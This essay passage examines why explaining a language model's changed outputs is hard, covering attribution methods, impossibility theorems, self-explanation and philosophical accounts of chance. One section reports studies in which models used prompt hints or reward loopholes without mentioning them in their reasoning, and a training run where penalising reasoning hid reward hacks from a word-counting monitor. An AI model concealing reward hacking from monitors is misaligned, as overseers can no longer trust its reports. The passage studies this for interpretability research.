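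Rudin prefers models that people can follow from the start. She points to a list of three rules, based only on age and the number of past crimes, that predicts reoffending as accurately as COMPAS does with more than 130 inputs. She has also proposed a requirement that few black boxes would meet. As *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes it, deployers would have to prove that no interpretable model is similarly accurate before using a black box for a decision that deeply affects lives.

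Her evidence comes mostly from tables of data with meaningful columns, where simple models often do as well as complex ones. No one has built a short list of rules that can write a letter. Her argument is a decent reason not to use language models for bail decisions, but it is little help to someone who already runs one and wants to know why its outputs changed last week.

The claim that explanations must be wrong is also weaker for a late change. An account of why B's probability rose from 0.4 to 0.7 doesn't have to reproduce the whole network, so it could in principle be both complete and short. The COMPAS problem remains, because many different causes would fit the same rise.

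### Reading attention weights

Attention weights were an early favourite for scoring words. In a simple text classifier, the network turns each word $t$ into a vector $h_t$ and gives it a weight $\alpha_t$. The weights are positive and add up to 1, and the network makes its prediction from the weighted sum:

$$h_\alpha = \sum_t \alpha_t h_t$$

Researchers would colour each word according to its weight and read the result as the reason for the prediction.

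Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention weights measure each word's importance in recurrent networks, an older design that processes text in sequence. If the weights measure importance, they should at least agree with other measures, such as how much deleting a word changes the prediction. On a scale where 0 means no correspondence between two rankings and 1 means the same order, agreement between attention and deletion averaged about 0.3 on long film reviews and between 0.05 and 0.14 on newsgroup posts.

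They then looked for other weights that would give the same prediction. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste", which looks like a good reason for the prediction. An alternative set highlighted "was" and left the prediction essentially unchanged. Randomly shuffling the weights typically changed the output for that review by only 0.006.

In a simpler network that did not mix information between words before applying attention, the attention weights agreed more closely with gradients, another measure of importance. Agreement on the long film reviews was about 0.65, compared with 0.37 for the recurrent network. This is probably because each vector in a recurrent network already contains information about neighbouring words, so a high weight on "waste" also applies to the words around it.

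Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied within months in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They accepted the weak correlations but not the argument from alternative weights. A trained part of the network computes the real weights, but Jain and Wallace had overwritten them one text at a time, without showing that any trained model would produce the alternatives. Wiegreffe and Pinter also thought the standard was too strict, because attention might provide *an* explanation without being the only possible one.

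They proposed four tests:

- They forced all weights to be equal. On two news datasets the classifier did almost as well as before, so those datasets couldn't show whether attention explains anything.
- They retrained the model from eight random starting points. On one class of diabetes records the weights varied a lot between ordinary runs, which made the alternative weights there seem less remarkable.
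- They trained a complete adversarial model to make similar predictions with different weights. This was possible, but the weights differed less than those Jain and Wallace had found.
- They gave each set of weights to a simpler network that sees every word in isolation.

The last test produced these F1 scores, a measure of classification accuracy on which 1 is perfect:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes records | Anaemia records | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
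|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original attention model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original attention weights evidently contain useful information about which words matter for the task, and in three of the four datasets the adversarial weights contain much less. This is good evidence against the charge that attention weights are arbitrary. But a word can be useful for classifying film reviews in general without having caused the model's classification of a particular review.

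Deleting words tests that more directly. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) describes an experiment in which Serrano and Smith removed words and watched how quickly the decision flipped. Rankings that combined attention with gradients predicted the important words better than attention alone.

Attention weights are harder to interpret in a transformer, because every layer has many sets of them and mixes the words further. Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Explain't*, followed the word vectors through the layers and found that by the middle of the network they no longer closely resembled the words they started from. A strong weight between the positions of "Labradoodle" and "dog" may therefore not connect those two words at all. When they shuffled the word vectors or added noise to the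 attention scores, the attention maps still looked linguistically sensible, so an auditor could easily read an explanation into them.

The same paper criticises a second method, which predicts human-listed properties of a concept from its word vector. The evidence here is weaker than the wording suggests. The researchers report that shuffled properties were nearly as predictable as real ones, but on one dataset the score was 0.25 for real properties and 0.10 for shuffled ones. Shuffling also lowers the best score the method could reach, from 0.27 to 0.13, and accounting for this narrows the gap. In another test, they randomised only the category labels and kept the other properties, so it's not surprising that the score barely fell. The word vectors also came from BERT, an older model that fills in missing words instead of writing text, and results for current generative models could differ.

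### Gradients and a scrambled network

A gradient measures how much the output would change if one number in the input changed slightly. It can miss an important input if the output has levelled off. For example, a function might equal $x$ up to $x = 1$ and stay at 1 afterwards. At $x = 2$ its gradient is zero, although setting $x$ to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0.

Integrated Gradients deals with this by adding up the gradients along a straight path from a baseline $\bar x$, an input that stands for "nothing there", to the real input $x$:

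$$\mathrm{IG}_j(x) = (x_j - \bar x_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_j}\big(\bar x + \alpha(x - \bar x)\big)\,d\alpha$$

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the score is 2 × ½ = 1, the full rise in the output. In general, the scores of all inputs add up to $F(x) - F(\bar x)$, a property called completeness. For a language model, $F$ could be the gap between the logits of B and A, and each token's score would be the sum of the scores of the numbers in its vector.

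People often judged such methods by whether the highlighted parts looked right. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that this can be badly misleading with images. They replaced a trained image classifier's learned weights with random numbers, starting with the layers nearest the output and working back. A method that explains the trained network should produce a very different picture for a network that has learned nothing, but two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, produced almost the same picture throughout.

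In a second test, the team trained networks on randomly assigned labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the labels. An explanation of how a network recognises a handwritten zero should change when the network has never learned what a zero is, but Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit. The researchers compared the failing methods to an edge detector, which finds outlines in an image without using any trained model.

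Plain gradients and ordinary GradCAM passed the test. Integrated Gradients had a mixed result. The signs of its scores were scrambled almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized. Someone who looked only at the picture could mistake an untrained network's map for a real explanation.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of these tests depend on the data. Both plain and Guided Backpropagation passed on images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. So a method that fails on one dataset won't necessarily fail on others.

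Even so, any method meant to explain a fine-tune should at least pass the first test. A fine-tune usually changes the weights far less than randomizing them does, so a method whose output stays the same when the whole network is randomized can't detect the fine-tune. Researchers could run the same test on any tool for language models before relying on it for a before-and-after comparison.

### What the impossibility theorem rules out

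In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that attribution methods that are both complete and linear can leave users no better off than guessing. A method is complete if its scores account for the whole output. It is linear in their sense if, whenever the inputs don't interact, each input gets the score it would get alone. Integrated Gradients meets both conditions, and so does SHAP, which averages an input's effect over many combinations of the other inputs.

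The user in their set-up wants to know what the model would do if one input were somewhat different. Would the output go up or down? Would it move at all? The user has some rule for turning a score into an answer. Its sensitivity is the chance of catching the behaviour when it is there, and its specificity is the chance of correctly ruling it out, each taken for the worst-case model. For every such rule,

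$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin flip scores 0.5 on both and so does as well as this limit allows.

A small invented example shows why. Let $x$ be the input, with a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 2. One model outputs $x$, and another outputs $3x$ up to $x = 1$ and $4 - x$ after that. Both output 0 at the baseline and 2 at the actual value, so any complete method gives the input a score of 2 in both models. But increasing the input slightly from 2 raises the first model's output and lowers the second's.

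The theorem needs two assumptions. The first is that the input can vary around its current value and the baseline lies at least partly outside the range the user is asking about. The second is that the family of possible models is rich enough to include ones that behave in any chosen way near the input and vary freely elsewhere, a condition ordinary neural networks meet. Under these assumptions, Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any score and any behaviour near the input, some model in the family has both.

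Comparing a word's scores before and after a fine-tune doesn't reliably show whether the model's response to that word changed. The model may respond quite differently even if the score is the same. A different score doesn't prove that the response changed either, since two models can behave identically around an input and still receive different scores.

Explanation methods might do better on real models than a worst-case theorem implies, so the researchers also ran experiments. They trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and compared the methods' scores with how the networks' outputs changed when the inputs changed. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment. Simpler local methods, including plain gradients, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method clearly beat chance on images.

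The theorem does not cover every kind of score or every question. All the usual methods work on linear models, and plain gradients perfectly answer questions about small enough changes. The exception for gradients doesn't help much with text, because swapping one word for another is a change that can't be made arbitrarily small. Bilodeau and colleagues stated their assumptions for continuous inputs, though they say the results extend to sufficiently rich discrete ones.

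The most useful exception is to change an input and run the model again to see what happens. For ten features of a model whose output can't change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs would catch a meaningful effect more than 90% of the time without false alarms. That is a lot of computation, but removing a line from a prompt and rerunning it applies the same idea with much less.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) also shows that scores for single features can fail even on very simple functions when the features are correlated, and that scores for groups of features can do better. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Prompts contain many correlated features. If two sentences give the same instruction in different words, separate scores for them may be meaningless, but a score for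 the pair could still be informative.

Language models also add practical problems. Palikhe, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Transparent AI*, note that the computation needed for exact SHAP scores grows exponentially with the number of features, and that it is unclear what should replace a removed word. They also describe a comparison between a version of SHAP for text and LIME, which fits a simple model around a single input. The comparison rated explanations by user preference, which measures plausibility.

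### The model's own account

Advait Sarkar, a researcher at Microsoft, argues in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* that when someone asks a model why it produced an output, its answer is not an explanation. The model writes the answer by predicting tokens that fit the request for reasons. This is the same procedure that produced the output, and it includes no step that inspects the weights or activations behind that output. Sarkar calls the answer an "exoplanation" because it comes from outside the process it is supposed to describe.

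He gives the example of the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. They had tried to check the cases by asking ChatGPT, which replied that the cases were real and could be found in legal databases.

Sarkar argues that asking for the answer and the reasons in one prompt doesn't solve the problem. The request may improve the answer, but the reasons are still predicted text. He thinks such text can be useful if nobody mistakes it for an account of the mechanism. People also rarely explain their own behaviour in terms of neurons. A user who gets a spreadsheet formula from a model mostly needs to know what the formula does, and a model can often explain that well.

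This argument needs a small qualification for transformers. When a model explains itself in the same conversation, attention gives it access to activations from earlier positions, including some of those that led to its answer. Sarkar makes his conclusion conditional on the model lacking this access. But even with access, a model that has learned to write convincing reasons may do so without using those activations or reporting them accurately.

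His case is stronger when the question is about a late change. A fine-tuned model runs on its new weights and has no copy of the old ones. After a prompt edit, the model usually sees only the new prompt. If someone asks why it now chooses B, it can still produce a fluent answer, but it has nothing to compare itself with unless the user or some special training supplies a comparison.

### Reasoning that leaves out the hint

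Reasoning models write out their thinking, known as a chain of thought, before they give an answer. Unlike an explanation requested afterwards, the chain of thought can therefore affect the answer, although it doesn't have to.

Anthropic tested this in 2025 in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, by Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues. They gave models multiple-choice questions twice, once normally and once with a hint in the prompt, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured answer A. They kept the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer, and checked whether it said in its reasoning that it had used the hint. The hint was in effect a late prompt change, and they identified it as the cause of the switch by comparing the outputs, without relying on the model's reasoning.

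Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average across six kinds of hint, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. Anyone relying on the written reasoning to learn why an answer had changed would usually have missed the hint's influence. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so the omissions were not due to brevity.

The team also trained models in six settings, each with a deliberate loophole that earned full reward for a wrong answer. The models learned to exploit the loophole in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the settings they mentioned it in their reasoning less than 2% of the time. The reasoning was an even worse guide to this late change, a round of training.

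METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, replied in August 2025 that these hints were too easy, because a model can copy an answer from its prompt without working anything out. When METR gave models harder hints that they could use only by doing a calculation, the models almost always wrote out the relevant steps. The written reasoning is more reliable when the model can't do the task without it.

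This is a good reply to the worry that a model is planning something complicated, but it helps less with many late changes. A new phrase in a prompt or a small shift in the weights can tip the model from A to B without the model needing to write anything down, so both work much more like the professor's remark than like a calculation.

Training can also change what the reasoning reveals. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which a penalty for reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task properly) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. Its numbers appear in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

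During training, hacking-related words became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

As a rough illustration, suppose there were 100 hacks at the start, and that the 26% rise applies to their number. About 11 of the 100 would have been silent, and about 89 mentioned in the reasoning. At the end there would be 126 hacks, about 46 silent and 80 mentioned. The silent hacks would have roughly quadrupled, while the mentioned ones fell by only about a tenth. The 61% figure is for words, which evidently fell much faster than the number of hacks mentioned. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown a large improvement while the behaviour got worse.

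In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the amount of hack-related talk stayed about the same. This suggests the penalty was the cause, although it is only one comparison. Google presents the episode as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

This is a bigger problem for before-and-after comparisons than constant unfaithfulness would be. If a model's reasoning always omitted 11% of its hacks, an investigator could still use changes in the reasoning to track changes in behaviour. Here, the late training changed the reasoning and the behaviour in opposite directions.

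How easily this happens may depend on the model. Cheng also reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than all current models on CoTControl, a benchmark of how well models control what they write in their reasoning. Nobody knew this when the model came out because the benchmark didn't exist yet. A model with more control over its reasoning could more easily leave things out of it, though a high score doesn't show that the model does so.

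### Training a model to report on itself

Even if ordinary training does not encourage models to describe their computations accurately, special training might. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that this is unlikely to work for existing models because they lack the internal model of themselves needed to convey how they work. Two other studies from 2025 suggest that this view is too pessimistic.

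In *Self-Interpretability*, Dillon Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and a smaller version of it to make choices according to randomly generated preferences, such as weighing natural light twice as heavily as quiet when choosing between flats. The models learned the preferences from examples of choices and could then report with fair accuracy how much weight they gave each attribute. Further training on such reports made the models' reports more accurate, including for decisions outside that training. Because the researchers had set the preferences, they could check each report against them.

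In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Belinda Li and colleagues measured what certain features represent, how activation patching changes an output, and which input tokens influence an answer. They then trained models to predict those results in words, and the models could do so for new cases. A model trained to explain its own computations tended to do better than a different model trained to explain those same computations, even when the other model was more capable, which is some evidence for the privileged access hypothesis.

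These results count against the claim that a language model can never explain itself, but they don't justify the usual practice of simply asking it. The training needs correct answers, which the researchers had to get by choosing the preferences or intervening on the network, and any mistakes in those answers will carry over into the model's reports. A later fine-tune could also make the reports less accurate, much as the penalty in Google's run made the reasoning less open, so someone would have to measure their accuracy again after each change.

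## The case that probabilistic models resist explanation

Better self-reports wouldn't satisfy everyone. Some people think that language models resist explanation because they are probabilistic, whatever method an investigator uses.

*AI Explainability Explained* (2025), by the law firm Debevoise, contrasts language models with older algorithms, which follow if-then branches that a reviewer with enough time can retrace. The firm writes that a language model's outputs "are probabilistic and therefore defy step by step tracing".

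Debevoise believes that most decisions by generative AI can already be explained to the standard people expect of human decision-makers. A doctor can treat an infection without tracing every immune cell, and the firm thinks people affected by an AI decision often don't need every detail either. Under US law, for example, a lender who refuses a mortgage must give the main reasons but not the exact weight of every factor. But Debevoise doesn't explain how to get the main reasons out of a language model, and it warns that the model's own account of them is almost certainly inaccurate.

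Others who argue for a limit tend to blame complexity. The Financial Stability Institute (FSI) writes that complex models such as these are often difficult to explain. In *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, Atsushi Suzuki and Jing Wang want AI governance to assume that "the faithfulness of AI explanations is always incomplete". Quan Cheng of Tsinghua University (not the Vincent Cheng quoted earlier) goes furthest, arguing in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) that the valuable capabilities lie "precisely in the part that cannot be fully captured" by rules people can read.

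### Four claims that sound like one

Debevoise's remark about probability comes straight after one about billions of parameters and dozens of hidden layers, so a reader could easily take the two for a single argument. People who call these models inexplicable may mean any of four things:

- The output is a random draw. This is true only when the decoder samples, and it matters only for explaining a particular output.
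- The served system varies from run to run. A provider's hardware and software can shift the computed probabilities slightly even when the prompt stays the same, which makes a past run harder to reproduce.
- Training is random. The same fine-tune with its examples in a different order might have produced a somewhat different model. But an investigator has one finished set of weights to study, so this matters mainly for the question of why training produced them.
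- The model is too complex for any short account. Billions of numbers contribute to each output, and perhaps no description short enough to read captures what they do.

An engineer can remove the randomness from a language model by saving one set of weights, running it on a machine that always computes the same result, and using greedy decoding. In the earlier example, the model run this way always wrote A before the late change and now always writes B, but the engineer still doesn't know why it writes B. A one-line program that prints B with probability 0.7 and A otherwise is just as random as the language model when it samples, and anyone can see how the program works.

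Suzuki and Wang build this separation into their definition of an AI system, which they treat as an ordinary function of the input $x$ and a string of random numbers $u$. For a deterministic system, the string is empty. In the example, the decoder might draw a number between 0 and 1 and write B if the number is below 0.7, so a draw of 0.55 would produce B. An engineer who recorded that number could retrace every step, so sampling alone doesn't prevent step-by-step tracing.

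### What philosophers say about chance events

Philosophers of science have argued for decades about whether anyone can explain a chance event, and most of the argument starts from Carl Hempel's work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* describes his basic model, in which explaining an event means deducing it from laws of nature and the circumstances, as an astronomer deduces the position of Mars.

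When the laws give only probabilities, no such deduction is possible. Hempel therefore added a second model, the inductive-statistical model. Suppose John Jones recovers from a streptococcus infection after taking penicillin. On this model, the penicillin explains his recovery if patients who take it are highly likely to recover. If the probability is low (the encyclopedia gives below 0.5 as an example), the penicillin does not explain why Jones got better.

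Hempel's account fits the A and B example badly. B's probability of 0.7 is above one half but far below the practical certainty he had in mind. On his account, an output of A, with probability 0.3, would have no explanation. A fine-tune that raised B's probability from 0.1 to 0.4 would also explain nothing about any particular B, even though it made B four times as probable.

Longer outputs are even less probable. If each token in a 100-token reply had a probability of 0.9, the whole reply had a probability of about 1 in 38,000. Under Hempel's rule, nearly everything a language model writes would be inexplicable, including replies in which every token was by far the most likely choice.

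Railton (1978), in *A Deductive-Nomological Model of Probabilistic Explanation*, makes a similar complaint with a wheel of fortune that has 99 red stops and one black one. On Hempel's account, we can explain why the wheel stopped on red but not why it stopped at that particular red stop, although it had to stop somewhere.

Richard Jeffrey had already objected that a statistical explanation isn't an argument that the event was to be expected. He preferred to speak of understanding the process, because "the explanation is the same no matter what the outcome". In the example, one would describe how the model arrives at 0.7 and 0.3 and add only that B came up this time. Jeffrey made an exception for outcomes so probable that people can treat them as certain. Railton saw no reason to treat these differently, and he seems right.

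Wesley Salmon attacked Hempel from another direction. Salmon (1971), in *Statistical Explanation*, imagines someone who takes vitamin C and gets over a cold within a week. Almost everyone who takes vitamin C recovers that fast, so the case passes Hempel's test, but almost everyone else does too. A man who takes his wife's birth control pills and avoids pregnancy passes it as well. For Salmon, the facts in an explanation have to make a difference to the probability:

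$$P(\text{B} \mid \text{late change}) \neq P(\text{B} \mid \text{no late change})$$

The standard example is paresis, a brain disease that only people with untreated syphilis develop. Most of them never get it, so Hempel can't use syphilis to explain why a particular patient has paresis. Salmon can use it, because the probability of paresis would have been zero without syphilis. On his account the late change can also explain a B, though it made a smaller difference, since the model was already writing B in four runs out of ten. The change is relevant to an A too, because it lowered A's probability from 0.6 to 0.3, and Salmon regarded the usual rise in probability as only a by-product of what makes an explanation work.

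Salmon's test is useful for investigating a late change. If the model wrote B with a probability of 0.95 both before and after a fine-tune, Hempel's rule would still allow someone to explain a B by citing the fine-tune, just as it would allow them to credit vitamin C for recovery from a cold that would probably have cleared up anyway. Salmon's test rules this out by comparing the two versions of the model.

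Relevance isn't enough for Railton, however. A falling barometer makes bad weather more probable without causing it, and even a true causal law leaves people "in the dark" until someone describes the mechanism. His own example is a uranium-238 nucleus that happens to emit an alpha particle during a brief interval $\theta$. The explanation runs as follows:

1. Quantum theory shows how a particle can escape from such a nucleus, and implies that any of them will emit one within $\theta$ with probability $1 - e^{-\lambda\theta}$, where $\lambda$ is the element's decay constant.
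2. This was an undisturbed uranium-238 nucleus.
3. So it had that probability of decaying.
4. And it did decay.

The probability is tiny, because these nuclei last billions of years on average. Railton still thinks the explanation is complete, because asking why the small chance came true means asking for "chances without chance".

For the language model, the corresponding steps are: an account of how these weights turn this text into a probability of 0.7 for B, the fact that the model received the text, the conclusion that B had that probability, and the remark that B came up. Only the last step involves randomness, and it takes one short sentence to state. The hard part is the account of the mechanism, which explaining a deterministic network would also require. Running the network shows that the probability is 0.7 but, like the barometer, doesn't explain why.

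Railton's account also shows how an average can mislead. Suppose a tester sees B in 70% of runs, but half the prompts give B a probability of 0.9 and half give it 0.5. An explanation of a single B that cites a probability of 0.7 is false, because no prompt gave B that probability. Railton makes the same point with an imaginary uranium sample containing two kinds of nuclei with different decay rates.

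He meant his account only for real physical chance, and he excluded roulette wheels and similar devices: "if something does not happen by chance, it cannot be explained by chance." Computers usually sample with pseudo-random numbers, which a deterministic program generates. Strictly, a B produced that way has an ordinary explanation that includes the generator's state. That explanation is true but almost useless, because the generator's state has nothing to do with the prompt or the fine-tuning, so it seems more sensible to treat the draw as if it were real chance.

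There is also a view stricter than any of these, on which only deductions explain. Salmon, in *Four Decades of Scientific Explanation*, called it untenable, given how strongly physics suggests that the world is indeterministic. Applied to a single run after the late change, the accounts compare like this:

| Account | Can it explain a B (probability 0.7)? | Can it explain an A (probability 0.3)? |
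|---|---|---|
| Deduction only | No | No |
| Hempel | Doubtful | No |
| Jeffrey | Only the process behind it | Only the process behind it |
| Salmon | Yes | Yes |
| Railton | Yes, if the draw counts as chance | Yes, if the draw counts as chance |

Even the strictest account allows an explanation of the change in probability from 0.4 to 0.7, because chance plays no part in it. The randomness of sampling can rule out explanations only of individual outputs.

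### Why B rather than A?

Even people who accept explanations of chance events may balk at explaining why one outcome happened rather than another. Lewis, in *Causal Explanation*, holds that explaining an event means giving some information about its causal history. Explaining why it happened rather than an alternative requires something narrower, a part of that history that would have been missing if the alternative had happened.

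Lewis uses his 1979 visit to Melbourne as an example. He went there rather than to Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington because Monash University invited him. His liking for good philosophy and plenty of trains also contributed, but it would have contributed to a trip to any of the other cities too.

A chance outcome has no such distinguishing part, because the weights, the text and the probabilities would all have been the same if the model had written A. Lewis therefore thinks that nobody can explain why it wrote B rather than A, even if B's probability was 0.999. There can still be an answer to the plain question of why it wrote B.

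It is less clear whether that answer includes the late change. Lewis counts something as a cause of a chance event if the event would otherwise have been "very much less probable". Without the late change, B's probability would have been 0.4, which is arguably not very much lower than 0.7. But Lewis wanted his account of explanation to work with other theories of probabilistic causation, and a theory that accepts any rise in probability would count the late change as a cause.

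Hitchcock (1999), in *Contrastive Explanation and the Demons of Determinism*, calls this kind of position "an untenable compromise". He argues that if people can explain an undetermined outcome at all, they can also explain why it occurred rather than another. He had earlier approached contrasts through a probabilistic theory of causation, in *The role of contrast in causal and explanatory claims*. One way to apply the idea to the example is to say that anything that shifts the odds between two outcomes helps explain why one occurred rather than the other. The late change moved the odds of B against A from 0.67 to 2.33, so it would be part of the reason the model wrote B rather than A.

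The dispute also matters for free will. *The demand for contrastive explanations* (Elzein, 2018) describes the view, held by some philosophers, that people are responsible only for choices that have a contrastive explanation. On this view, if undetermined choices never have one, nobody is responsible for them.

Someone investigating a late change can mostly ignore this dispute, because they usually need to explain a difference between two versions of the model. Lipton gives the example of Smith, who contracted paresis, and Jones, who didn't. The fact that only Smith had untreated syphilis can explain the difference. In the same way, an investigator can cite the late change to explain why the model wrote B this week when it wrote A last week.

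The reply is weaker here than it is for Smith and Jones, because Jones couldn't have developed paresis without syphilis, but the unchanged model could easily have written B. Two runs of the unchanged model give A and then B with a probability of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Making the late change between the runs raises that probability to 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. A single A followed by a single B is therefore poor evidence that the change did anything.

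### What the complexity theorems cover

The complexity arguments are more serious, since they would apply even if nobody ever sampled outputs. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) states one of them mathematically, using Kolmogorov complexity $K(f)$, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes a function $f$. A function can have a long output and low complexity. For example, a short loop can print "01" a million times.

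Rao treats a model as a function $f$ and an explanation as another function $g$ that imitates it. The Complexity Gap Theorem then states that, for some constant $c$,

$$K(g) < K(f) - c \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) \neq g(x) \text{ for at least one input } x$$

The proof is by contradiction. If $g$ agreed with $f$ everywhere, the short program for $g$ would also compute $f$, and it would be shorter than the shortest program for $f$.

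This is a precise version of Rudin's claim that explanations must be wrong. It does not depend on chance, because Rao's $f$ gives exactly one output for each input, as a language model does under greedy decoding.

The theorem is also weaker than it may sound, because a single disagreement satisfies it, out of more possible inputs than anyone could test. Rao tries to show that errors can be frequent by arguing that almost any explanation shorter than a random table of yes-or-no answers will be wrong on at least a quarter of the entries. That can't be right as stated, because a program could store three quarters of a large table, guess the more common answer for the rest, and be wrong on at most an eighth. The proof works for explanations up to about 18% of the table's length. Even then, it concerns random tables, and a language model that has learned grammar and facts is far from random.

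Rao accepts that a small region of a model can have a much simpler explanation than the whole model. A smooth function hardly changes close to a given input, so one number describes it there within the permitted error. Rao's proof is less convincing for larger regions, because it leaves out the space needed to store all the numbers the explanation would need. A single number would also be an odd explanation, because "around here the probability of B is 0.7" is what the investigator wanted explained.

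Suzuki and Wang prove a result that covers sampled outputs as well as deterministic ones. Let $Q(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the model gives to an answer $y$ on prompt $x$. Let $|e_x|$ be the length of an explanation for that prompt, with $L$ bits per character, and let $C(y \mid x)$ be the length of the shortest program that produces the answer from the prompt. Then, for every completely faithful explanation,

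$$-\log Q(y \mid x) + L|e_x| + 2\log(L|e_x| + 1) \;\ge\; C(y \mid x) + c$$

They call an explanation "completely faithful" if a computer can recover the model's probabilities from it to any desired precision. Standard compression methods can then use those probabilities to encode the answer in about $-\log Q(y \mid x)$ bits. The explanation and the code together reconstruct the answer, so their combined length can't be much shorter than the answer's shortest description. If good answers have to be complicated and the model gives them a high probability, the code is short, so the explanation has to be long.

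For any one prompt, the theorem can't require an explanation much longer than the answer, because the shortest description of an answer is never much longer than the answer itself. Suppose an answer's shortest description is 10,000 bits and the model gives the answer a probability of $2^{-4000}$. Ignoring the constant, the explanation must have about 6,000 bits, which is roughly 850 characters of plain text, or a longish paragraph. The theorem can require longer explanations for images, or if the network's internal values count as part of the output, as the paper suggests.

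For a choice between two tokens, it requires almost nothing. By the paper's definition, the line "A 0.3, B 0.7" is a completely faithful explanation of the model's behaviour on that prompt, but it doesn't show why B became more common. Suzuki and Wang treat shortness as necessary but not sufficient for an explanation that people can understand, and they recommend explaining the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use.

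### Irreducible computations and expert systems

Stephen Wolfram, the physicist and software entrepreneur, bases his argument on computational irreducibility. A computation is irreducible if there is no faster way to find its result than to carry out every step. As Cheng summarises the argument, forcing machine learning to be understandable would prevent it from using the power of such computations.

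Wolfram's best-known examples are rows of black and white cells that update according to a fixed rule, with no randomness. Irreducibility means that people can't predict such a system by a shortcut, but someone explaining a change after the fact doesn't need one, because they can run both versions to the end. If flipping one cell at the start alters the pattern a thousand steps later, two runs are enough to show that the flip caused the difference. There may still be no simple explanation of how the effect spread, so irreducibility gives more reason to doubt accounts of mechanisms than claims about causes.

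Cheng's own argument, which also doesn't depend on chance, is a proof by contradiction. If a set of readable rules completely described a language model, the rules would amount to an expert system, the kind of program that AI developers built in the 1980s by interviewing specialists and writing down their knowledge as if-then rules. But expert systems turned out to be much weaker than language models, so Cheng concludes that no such set of rules exists.

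The mistake is to generalize from the expert systems that people built to every possible set of rules. Rules that completely described a language model would produce the same outputs, so they would be exactly as capable. If they count as an expert system, at least one expert system isn't weaker than a language model, and there is no contradiction. Specialists and programmers couldn't write such rules by hand, but that doesn't show that the rules don't exist.

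In one sense they clearly do exist. A network is a finite list of simple operations, such as addition and multiplication, and a person could read any one of them, though nobody could take in the whole list. Cheng half concedes this when discussing Cook Ding, a butcher in the ancient Chinese text *Zhuangzi* whose skill depends on the angle of his wrist, the thickness of the blade, the gaps between the bones and much else. Cheng writes that a thick enough manual could cover every case in theory, but not in practice. So the argument is about length, and Rao's theorem is a more careful treatment of length.

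The conclusion is also too strong. Even if readable rules can't describe a whole model, they might still describe some of its valuable capabilities. For example, they might explain how it adds numbers but not how it writes jokes, and both abilities are useful.

Cheng also cites Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that a model can't explain itself. That theorem concerns what certain formal systems can prove, and it doesn't stop a program from printing its own complete code. Belinda Li and colleagues have trained models that predict some results of interventions on their own computations. This is a modest form of self-explanation, but more than one would expect if Cheng were right.

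### A short account of a difference

These arguments leave open the possibility of explaining what a specific change did, as Cheng's example of the butcher Cook Ding can illustrate. If somebody swapped his knife for a thicker one and his cuts became ragged, it would be easy to explain what went wrong, even though nobody can write down his whole skill. Giving him back the old knife would test the explanation. Cheng allows for this kind of work and recommends that interpretability research build local causal understanding instead of pursuing a complete account.

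To state the same point mathematically, write $f$ for the base model, $f'$ for the fine-tuned one, and $K(f' \mid f)$ for the length of the shortest program that computes $f'$ with access to $f$. This number can be small even when both models are very complex. If the only effect of a fine-tune were to add 1.25 to B's logit whenever the text mentioned cake, one line would describe the difference completely. Rao's theorem doesn't limit this explanation, because the theorem concerns explanations that have to imitate the whole model on their own.

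If engineers can repeat a fine-tune exactly, then the training data, the training script and its random choices determine $f'$ from $f$. The difference between $f$ and $f'$ therefore can't be more complex than those materials, however many billions of weights changed. A prompt edit, which may be ten words long, limits the complexity of the difference in the same way.

Such a recipe is complete and fairly short, but it explains little. Someone who knows only that the model was trained on these documents can't tell whether the documents' claims or their formatting raised B's probability. An investigator has to find that out by other means, and complexity theory doesn't help.

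Lewis would accept an explanation that leaves out most of an event's causal history. He compares that history to treasure from a shipwreck, scattered over the sea floor, where each coin is worth having even though nobody will ever collect them all.

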